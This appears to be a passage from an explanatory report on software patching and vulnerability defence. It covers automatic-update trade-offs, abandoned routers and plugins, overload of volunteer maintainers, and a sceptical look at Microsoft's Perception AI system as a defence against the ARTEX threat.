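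Automatic updates remove most of the patching work for browsers and phones. A hospital or factory may need to test an update first, because a failed one could stop its machines. Automatic updating also lets a hacker who takes over the supplier send malicious code to every customer.

Some systems have nobody to fix them, such as an old router that its manufacturer no longer supports or a website plugin that its author has abandoned. Content management systems and their plugins, which run many small websites, accounted for a third of the flaws that Garrity recorded as newly exploited. People can use cheap inference to find more flaws in abandoned software, but an owner who can't get a fix has to replace or disconnect the system. CISA issued a separate directive in 2026 about unsupported devices at the edge of federal networks.

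Reports can also overwhelm volunteer maintainers. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of bug-reporting programmes, including curl's, to backlogs of reports. A defender who sends a maintainer 100 unchecked findings may delay the fix for the one that matters.

### What Microsoft offers against ARTEX

Microsoft is promoting its AI system Perception as a defence against ARTEX. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) describes how the system turns one article about a threat into checks of whether a customer is exposed, rules for detecting the attack and a ranked list of fixes. Security teams have long done all three by hand, so only the automation is new. Because Microsoft sells Perception, its account is weak evidence of how well the system works.

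The underlying controls are not new either, which fits Microsoft's finding that ARTEX mainly speeds up familiar attacks. Microsoft's earlier general advice, as summarized by Practical 365, already recommended phishing-resistant login and prompt patching of internet-facing systems. Those measures would also have blocked the main routes in the certificate campaign, weak passwords and web application flaws, as long as a fix existed for each flaw.
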